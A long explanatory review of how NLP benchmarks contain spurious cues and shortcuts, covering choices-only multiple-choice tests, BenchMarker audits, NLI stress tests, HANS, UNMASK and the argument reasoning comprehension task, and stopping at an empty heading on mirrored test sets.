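### The written reasoning of newer models

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives investigators another source of evidence. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. This time the models saw no solved examples, but all of them scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy without the questions in only 15 of the 36 combinations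 of model and benchmark, and letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised it only slightly.

They then read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, half of which led to correct answers. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated options that were false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed what the question was. On ARC, reasoning with shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer, but on MMLU no strategy predicted success or failure. When a model guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures.

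Relying on a cue in the options can be hard to distinguish from inferring the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model first looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, since trees are the only renewable resource and aluminum is the only metal. This led it to infer a question about renewable resources, which seemed more common in school than one about metals, so it chose trees.

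All of this assumes that the written reasoning is faithful. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- The models usually kept the answers they had given without reasoning.
- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked more than 90% of the time.
- When the researchers tampered with the options in 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct one or inserting "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the change.

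These checks are weak. A justification invented after the fact would also let GPT-5 predict the answer, and a model may mention an obvious cue, such as a banana among scientific purposes, but not a subtler one. The researchers treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

When a model's reasoning suggests a shortcut, researchers can test for it by editing the item. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle. This is a single item, but the edit supported a kitchen rule that the researchers could find in the model's reasoning without suspecting it beforehand.

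### BenchMarker's flagged items

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between cues and inferred questions to audit test items automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A language model then judges whether each guess matches the original question. The tool flags an item as having a shortcut if most of the models find the right answer without guessing the right question. The judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items.

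The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Solved without the question | Flagged as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 52% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 21% |
| SAT (math) | 38% | 21% |
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| AQuA | 22% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% | 4% |
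| QASC | 13% | 4% |
| All items | 49% | 12% |

Balepur and colleagues gave ten models the complete items to see whether shortcuts inflate ordinary scores. The result depends on which items count as shortcuts. If every item solved without its question counts, the models are more accurate on those items (84.5%) than on the rest (69.0%). If only flagged items count, accuracy is 77% on both flagged items and the rest. When each benchmark has equal weight, accuracy is 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest.

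The second comparison is misleading, because the unflagged items are a mixture. The reported figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Items | Share | Accuracy with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the question, not flagged | 37% | 87% |
| Solved without the question, flagged | 12% | 77% |
| Not solved without the question | 51% | 69% |

The ten models thus do better on flagged items than on items that the three voting models could not solve from the options. Cues may be helping them, or the flagged items may be easier. The ten models are most accurate on the unflagged items that the voting models solved, probably because a familiar topic makes it easier both to answer a question and to guess the question from its options.

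A flag is also an uncertain sign of a shortcut, because some flagged items are lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two of them would be right on about 16% of items. That share would be closer to 25% if the models tended to guess alike. Luck could therefore explain most of the 21% of SAT math questions that were flagged.

The audit can also miss shortcuts, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. A model could pick "An apple core" because it is the odd one out, then work backward from that answer to guess a question about decay. BenchMarker would not flag the item, although the model did not use the guessed question to choose its answer.

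TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. BenchMarker flags only 6% of its items, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) found that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A decision tree applies a few fixed rules and cannot infer a question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's makers, explains that they wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of each other, which can make the correct option stand out. Wording is also a cue, since *Judging by the Cover* found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Strong models may well infer many of TruthfulQA's questions, but a model that cannot do so could still score well.

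### What the score says about the benchmark and the model

If a model scores well above chance on a benchmark when it sees only the answer choices, chance is the wrong baseline for that benchmark. If it gets 55% without the questions, 60% with them is only a five-point improvement. The investigator should first shuffle the options, because a model that favors one position will beat chance if the correct answers tend to be there, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out.

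A modest score from a prompted model doesn't show that the options are free of cues, since a model can learn from training to use cues that it misses when prompted. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 23% before training and 41% after (chance is 10%). Prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag whose makers had tried to remove such cues, than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%.

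Chandak and colleagues regard any such success as a defect of multiple-choice testing, whereas the work on written reasoning treats inferring the question as much less of a problem. They disagree partly about what the test should measure. Guessing that the apple core item is about decay takes knowledge of science, so it does little harm to a test of that knowledge. But people who ask a model a question rarely give it four possible answers, so a test of how well it answers them should not reward using the options. Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend withholding the options and having a second model compare the first model's own answer with the correct one.

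These scores don't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different answers. A model that ignores the question will get only one of each pair right. They ranked 12 models on 820 such questions and on the benchmarks the questions came from. The two rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples (1 would mean identical order). So no model's rank seems to come mainly from using the options alone. But if all 12 models relied on the options equally, the ranking would not change, so the comparison cannot rule this out.

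Some models seem to gain little from seeing the question. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly. The gap was wider when they reasoned before answering.

A model that uses the question can still depend on the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and finds that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options. For example, a model can try each option in a math problem until one fits. A choices-only test cannot detect this strategy, because the model needs the question to check each option.

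## Test sentences on which a suspected rule fails

Withholding the premise or the question shows how much the rest of an example reveals about the answer, but not which rule a model applies when it sees the full example. A challenge set can test whether the model applies a particular rule.

### Stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues looked for weaknesses to test by sorting a sample of errors made by one of the best MultiNLI models of the time. They attributed 29% of the errors to the number of words the two sentences share and 13% to negation words, which led the model to predict contradiction. They found no cause for 26%. They then wrote programs that produce large numbers of examples for six suspected weaknesses.

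| Test | How the program makes an example | What it is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story" | Knowledge of opposites |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number or add "more than" or "less than" | Reasoning about quantities |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Reliance on shared words |
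| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Reliance on words like "not" |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | Distraction by a long premise |
| Spelling | Misspell one word | Sensitivity to typing errors |

The added phrases are always true, so they cannot change the correct label. Human annotators agreed with the intended label on 91% of the word-overlap examples and 85% of the length examples, about as often as on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, which suggests that the phrases' odd wording did not make the examples much harder for people.

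All six models in the study lost accuracy on every test. The model whose errors Naik and colleagues had examined scored 74.2% on ordinary examples, 47.2% on the word-overlap test, and 39.5% on the negation test.

The wrong answers on the negation test suggest that models use a different rule from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, although the accuracy figures alone seem to confirm that rule. A model that followed it should label more entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions, but those errors did not increase, while wrong "neutral" answers did. Naik and colleagues suggest that the added phrase mattered mainly because it introduced words missing from the premise. In the word-overlap test, whose added phrase has no negation, the share of errors that were wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33–39% to 74–86% for five of the six models. The negation test apparently measured sensitivity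 to word overlap too.

The antonym test gave evidence of the same sensitivity from the other direction. The two sentences in each pair share all their words except one, and the correct label is contradiction. The models scored between 6% and 36%, compared with 33% for guessing, and on average 86% of their errors were "entailment" answers.

Naik and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness by giving a simple network extra training examples containing "and false is not true". Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but fell to 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "and green is not red", so the network had learned to ignore only one phrase. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), a small number of training examples closed the gap on the word-overlap and negation tests, but not on the spelling and length tests. Closing the gap so easily suggests that the model had lacked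 examples rather than ability, but it may also have learned only to ignore the phrase, as the earlier network did.

### HANS and its three rules

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided odd phrases by generating new sentences. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules, which they call heuristics. Each leads a model to answer "entailment" because of how the hypothesis resembles the premise.

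| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Example where it works | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
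| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

Each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it, because a complete grammatical unit in the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise.

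McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the MNLI training data rewards them:

| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

(Each row includes the examples in the rows below it.)

Even the 261 contradicting examples may not keep a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the rule and add an exception for negation. However, the 2,419 examples in the first row are only 0.6% of the MNLI training set. A model that learned to rely on overlap probably also learned a looser version of the rule, in which more shared words make entailment more likely.

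To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. One template puts a noun in a phrase directly before a verb whose subject is another noun, as in the pair about the senator and the lawyer. A program filled each of the 30 templates with different words 1,000 times, producing 30,000 examples. No example for one heuristic also fits a narrower one, so the hypotheses in the lexical overlap group are never unbroken runs of words from the premise.

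HANS uses two controls to rule out other explanations for a model's answers. First, its vocabulary consists mostly of people and of verbs for actions that any of them could plausibly perform. If HANS paired "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without comparing the sentences. Second, for verbs that can take different kinds of object, McCoy and colleagues chose only those that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that the template needs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data in which "believe" appears only before a noun.

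HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because people often disagree about whether a pair like "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge" is neutral or a contradiction. If a model answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the answer counts as non-entailment.

### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models, DAM, ESIM, SPINN and BERT, on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Gururangan and colleagues had already tested DAM and ESIM on Easy and Hard examples.

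| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that answered at random because the sentences were too hard would score about 50% in each of the HANS columns. Scores near zero therefore mean that something systematically led the models to the wrong answer.

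BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. Given sentences like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", it correctly rejected hypotheses like "The presidents saw the tourists" 39% of the time. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". When a sentence began with a clause like "Unless the senators ran", which leaves open whether they ran, BERT correctly rejected "The senators ran" about half the time. It never rejected a hypothesis that repeated the main clause of such a sentence, although the sentence leaves that open too.

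The sentences are not easy for people either. Crowd workers averaged 76% on them, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on the same sentences. McCoy and colleagues calculated the crowd average from 95 people after excluding another 105 who had missed at least one of ten very simple control items, so an unfiltered crowd would probably have done worse.

But people were about equally accurate on both kinds of example. The workers were right on 75% of the entailed examples and 77% of the others, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. If the workers had relied on overlap, they would have done much better on the entailed examples than on the others. HANS was hard for people without pushing them toward one answer, so general difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' scores.

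### What low scores establish

A model that strictly follows one of the heuristics will fail the HANS examples on which that heuristic gives the wrong answer. But failing them doesn't prove that a model follows the heuristic, because it can fail for other reasons.

One possible reason is a general preference for the answer "entailment". Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several large language models on HANS. With three solved examples in its prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the entailed pairs right and 0% of the others for all three heuristics, as the heuristics predict. But on ordinary MultiNLI examples with equally common labels, it scored 35.6%, close to the 33.3% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. It probably answered "entailment" to almost everything, whether or not the sentences shared words.

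BERT could not have reached 84% on MNLI by repeating one answer, so that explanation fails for it. BERT might still have answered "entailment" to HANS sentences because of something other than overlap, such as their simple style. HANS alone cannot rule this out, because all its hypotheses consist of words from the premise and it has no similar sentences with low overlap for comparison. The stress tests of Naik and colleagues provide part of this comparison for older models, which answered "neutral" more often when overlap was reduced. Later researchers applied attribution methods to HANS examples to see which words mattered.

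It is also unclear which of the three rules a model follows. A model that uses the broadest rule, lexical overlap, fails on all three groups. If DAM uses any of the rules, it must use this one, because it has no information about word order. BERT scores 39% on some templates and 0% on others, so it cannot be applying any of the rules without exceptions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt a broad rule with exceptions for some special cases.

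The scores also don't show that BERT lacks the necessary grammar. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think BERT has this information but did not learn from MNLI how it bears on entailment.

### Retraining with similar sentences

If the training data is at fault, better data should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. DAM still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap examples right because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor."

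As with "and false is not true", the models could have memorized the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked by leaving six templates at a time out of the added data and testing on those six. BERT's results varied widely:

| Pair from a template left out of training | Entailed? | BERT trained on MNLI | BERT trained on MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." → "The artist mentioned the senators." | no | 0% | 100% |
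| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor." → "The senator saw the actor." | no | 1% | 93% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." → "The senators ran." | no | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." → "The banker ran." | yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." → "The tourists supported the authors." | yes | 100% | 0% |
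| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." → "The presidents saw the tourists." | no | 39% | 8% |

The first three rows look like success, but the fourth casts doubt on the third. McCoy and colleagues left both the "unless" and "because" templates out of the added data, and the retrained model labeled nearly every example of both kinds non-entailment. It had apparently replaced one crude rule with the opposite one, and its average over the two templates fell from 75% to about 52%. Something similar happened with passive sentences. The added data still contained passives labeled non-entailment, and BERT may have learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

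Some of the improvement carried over to a dataset by other researchers, in which each sentence pair compares two things, such as a cat and a dog, and then swaps them. On the non-entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, which may explain the difference.

### One hundred runs of the same training

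Neural network training involves chance, and the HANS scores for BERT came from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They varied only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of its examples on average. On the non-entailed half of HANS, they differed far more:

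| Non-entailed examples | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all templates | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Lexical overlap, subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original 0% on swaps was at the bottom of the range, and another run might have led to a much less negative conclusion about BERT. The evidence of failure on the subsequence and constituent examples is stronger, because every run got less than a quarter of them right.

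These differences don't show in the MNLI score, so a developer who selects the model with the best score doesn't know which shortcut it uses. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding about the same 100 models. The models that did well on the overlap examples are in a different "basin" from those that did badly. Two models are in the same basin if the internal numbers of one can be changed gradually into those of the other without a large rise in errors along the way. The split suggests that chance early in training leads models to two different strategies, rather than to different degrees of the same one.

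### From templates to edits

CheckList and contrast sets generalize this kind of test. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues presented in "Beyond Accuracy", includes simple cases, invariance tests, and edits that should move the answer in a known direction. Contrast sets, from Gardner and colleagues, consist of real test examples edited by hand.

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of examples that isolate one rule, but the examples are repetitive. In HANS, for instance, thousands of sentences are about senators and lawyers. Contrast sets contain more natural language but take more work to write, and a failure on them does not identify the rule that caused it. Both methods depend on what the test writers think to vary.

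Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues and then edit the cues out of ordinary examples:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a small program that checks a sentence pair for the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A second language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same, and a third checks the result.
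4. The classifier under study labels both versions. If its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, it counts as using the pattern.

On MNLI, ten patterns remained after the second step, and three of them were versions of word overlap. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six, and both used all three overlap patterns. Reducing the overlap made both models less likely to answer "entailment" on ordinary sentences whose label had not changed. HANS lacks this comparison.

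One pattern shows why the last step is necessary. If the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high as otherwise, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. BERT used three other patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use, although both models were trained on the same data.

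Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern always changes something else in the sentence, and that when several patterns occurred together, the language model removed them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound for any single pattern. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the label. No person had to name a cue, but the language models were probably trained on text about word overlap and negation in NLI, so finding those cues is weaker evidence of discovery than finding unknown ones would be.

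Matton and colleagues use a similar edit to put a number on the strength of a shortcut. They assume a task with two labels and a cue with known values, such as a person's gender in a biography. An editor produces a version of each test example with each value, and the model gives a probability p for one of the labels. For a pair of cue values s and s′, the shift on example i is

dᵢ = log( pₛ / (1 − pₛ) ) − log( pₛ′ / (1 − pₛ′) )

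The strength of the shortcut is the absolute value of the average of dᵢ over the examples. If the cue has more than two values, the strength is the largest such result among all pairs of values.

In one experiment, models learned to tell attorneys from paralegals using training data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Under the experiment's assumptions, the log-odds of a model that learned this correlation exactly would shift by 2 × log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 5.9, between the male and female versions of a biography. If the rest of the biography fit both jobs equally well, the model would give "paralegal" a probability of 5% for a man and 95% for a woman. Matton and colleagues treat shifts below 0.5 as weak; a shift of 0.5 moves a probability from 50% to 62%.

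This measure can detect partial reliance that never changes an answer, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. Log-odds also make changes near the ends of the scale easier to see. A move from 95% to 99% is only four percentage points, but it is a shift of 1.65 in log-odds. However, the measure averages positive and negative shifts, so a cue that raises the probability in half of the examples and lowers it in the other half could appear to have no effect. Someone also has to name the cue first. Matton and colleagues use the measure only to help decide how to correct a model's predictions, and they did not test it on NLI.

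Their other task resembles HANS more closely. Models judged whether solutions to math problems were correct, and each problem came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the test data, that opinion accompanied 95% of the correct solutions and only 5% of the incorrect ones, so the users were usually wrong. Six language models with no special training for the task had an average AUC of 0.113, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because they mostly ranked solutions by the user's opinion.

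### Large language models on HANS

Large language models can attempt HANS without training on MNLI, but their results depend heavily on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model that was very large for its time reached 51.6% accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples and 73.2% when it contained several. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral that had only been pretrained. HANS has been public since 2019, so models could have memorized it. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves and found almost no text that matched HANS.

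Overall accuracy hides the direction of the errors. The separate scores that Yuan and colleagues give for entailed and non-entailed pairs are more informative:

| Model and instructions | Overlap: entailed / not | Subsequence: entailed / not | Constituent: entailed / not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no solved examples | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini-Pro, no solved examples | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
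| Mistral 7B, no solved examples | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |
| Llama 2 70B, no solved examples | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, three solved examples | 100% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| Llama 2 70B, three solved examples and written reasoning | 78% / 66% | 68% / 54% | 79% / 38% |

GPT-4 had no trouble with plain word overlap and made most of its errors on the narrower rules. Mistral 7B made the opposite error from BERT, rejecting many hypotheses that did follow from their premises. Llama 2 70B had no strong bias toward "entailment" on overlap pairs until its prompt included three solved MultiNLI examples, and then it scored like the models of 2019. It still got 58% on ordinary MultiNLI examples with that prompt, so it was not simply repeating one answer. The HANS score of a prompted model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

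Yuan and colleagues also repeated the negation stress test with several phrases, such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, which they attribute to a negation shortcut. But its score also fell to 67.4% when they inserted phrases like "red is red" five times, without any negation. Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the added phrases, as seems to have happened in the original stress tests.

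In 2026, researchers still use HANS to study small or specially trained models. Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), barely more than it would get by always answering "entailment". Amplifying attention heads that help the model process grammar raised its score to 54.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava report about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa after ordinary training on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a new training method raises the HANS scores of Llama and Qwen models trained on a small part of MNLI, mostly on the non-entailed examples. The strongest current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was and probably handle plain HANS sentences easily.

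Harder sentences can still reveal that a model relies on cues. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes a test with nested clauses, where a model can either work out who did what or pick the most plausible answer. Some sentences describe likely events and others unlikely ones, and the difference in scores measures how much the model relies on plausibility. At the sixth level of complexity, a Claude model that answered directly got 80.9% of the easy questions right for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. Reasoning raised these scores to about 95% and 92%, nearly closing the gap, but it helped Gemini and DeepSeek models more on the plausible sentences.

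On the hard questions, Claude scored only 18.0% and 15.6% on the two kinds of sentence without reasoning, and about 60% on both with it. The model did about equally badly when plausibility pointed to the right answer, so the difficulty must lie mainly in the structure of the sentences. Anyone who saw only the scores for implausible sentences might have blamed the plausibility shortcut for these errors too.

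## The argument comprehension task that BERT appeared to solve

Unlike HANS, which tests rules chosen in advance, a mirrored test set cancels every cue in one part of the input, including cues nobody has noticed. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) introduced a mirrored set for a task on which BERT had come close to the average human score. BERT did little better than guessing on the mirrored set.

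### Reasons, claims and warrants

People rarely state every step of an argument. Someone who says that it is raining and you should therefore take an umbrella assumes that getting wet is bad. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) call such an unstated link between a reason and a claim a warrant, and test whether a model can recognize it. Each item has a reason, a claim and two possible warrants:

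| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google. |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly. |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google. |
| Alternative warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google. |

The alternative warrant makes the same reason support the opposite claim. If every other search engine redirected to Google, choosing a different one would make no difference, and Google would be a harmful monopoly. A model that guesses between the two warrants is right half the time.

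The arguments come from readers' comments on 188 debates in the *New York Times*. Crowd workers summarized the reason a commenter gave, wrote the alternative warrant, and then changed that warrant as little as possible to produce the correct one. This order left an artifact, because the easiest way to reverse a statement is to add "not". Habernal and colleagues divided the 1,970 items by the year of the debate into 1,210 for training, 316 for validation (choosing among versions of a model) and 444 for testing.

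The artifact came to light in a 2018 competition with 21 systems. In *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) sorted the test items by how many systems had solved them and read the items at both extremes. All 21 systems were right on 32 items, and in each of these the correct warrant contained a negation. All 21 failed on 13 others, where the negation was in the alternative. One of these 13 has the same reason and claim about Google, but its correct warrant is that people can opt out of being indexed, and its alternative is that they cannot. The pattern could be found without suspecting negation beforehand, but someone had to read the items and notice it.

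### BERT's best run

The competition's winner, GIST, scored 71.2%, and the runner-up scored 60.6%. Niven and Kao then fine-tuned the large version of BERT 20 times with different random seeds, which determine the random parts of training. Five runs failed to train, a known problem with small datasets, and ended near 50%. The best run scored 77.0%, and the median of all 20 was 71.2%.

In a survey by Habernal and colleagues, 173 people answered ten questions each and averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao call this the score of untrained people, but it includes participants with extensive training in reasoning, who averaged 90.9%.

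The three-point gap understates how far BERT was behind people, because it compares the best of 20 runs with the average person. The median run was almost nine points behind. Even so, the result surprised Niven and Kao. The Google item seems to require knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirects affect a consumer's choice, and nobody had given BERT such facts for the task.

### How much one word gives away

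Niven and Kao measure a cue, such as the word "not", with three quantities:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not in the other.
- Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one.
- Coverage is applicability divided by the total number of items.

Take an invented set of ten items:

| Where "not" occurs | Items |
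|---|---|
| Only in the correct warrant | 4 |
| Only in the alternative warrant | 2 |
| In both | 1 |
| In neither | 3 |

The applicability of "not" is 6, its productivity is 4/6, or 0.67, and its coverage is 6/10, or 0.6. A model that always picks the warrant with "not" and guesses when the word doesn't help would get four of the six applicable items right and, on average, two of the other four. That is 60%. In general, the expected accuracy of such a model is

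accuracy = 0.5 + coverage × (productivity − 0.5)

Applied to the figures that Niven and Kao report for "not", the formula gives the last column of this table:

| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

The word "not" is a useful guide in the training data, but in the test data it would raise a model's score only from 50% to 52%, so it can't explain a score of 77%, or even 60%. Niven and Kao found other predictive words, including "is", "do" and "are", and pairs like "will not" and "cannot". They also report that BERT depended less on "not" than two simpler models did, and seemed to have learned when to ignore it. But they counted only single words and pairs, and did not identify which combination of cues produced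 BERT's answers.

Some of those cues may have come from how plausible the statements were, rather than from word statistics. For example, other search engines don't redirect to Google, so a model could reject the statement that they all do without using the argument. If the assumptions behind real comments are true more often than the invented alternatives, a model could beat chance by using knowledge of the world to pick the more believable statement.

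### Adding up the 77%

Niven and Kao trained BERT on parts of each item, as in the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, to find out how much of the score it could reach without a complete argument. They ran each version 20 times.

| Input | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% | 67.1% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% | 60.0% |
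| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

They then break down the 77%: BERT gets 71.2% from the warrants alone, the reason adds 3.8 points, and the claim adds 2.0. They conclude that spurious cues explain all of BERT's performance.

The sum matches the actual score only for the best runs. With medians, adding the reason lowers the score by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the same calculation gives 40.2% instead of the actual median of 71.2%. The medians are probably low because many of these runs failed to train, so the best run may be a better guide to what the input contains. But the best of 20 runs is also partly luck, and the gains of 3.8 and 2.0 points amount to only 17 and 9 of the 444 test items.

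The sum also assumes that the reason and the claim help a model on different items, and that they help only by providing cues. But the reason could also help legitimately. Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons that crowd workers thought pointed to the original claim. "People can choose not to use Google" suggests that the writer is defending Google, so a model could infer the missing claim and then choose the warrant that fits, much as a model can infer a missing multiple-choice question from its options.

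As with the hypothesis-only baselines, even a perfect match would show only what BERT can do with partial input. But the experiment does establish that BERT can reach 71% without seeing a reason or a claim, so a score of 77% is poor evidence that it understands arguments.

### The mirrored test set

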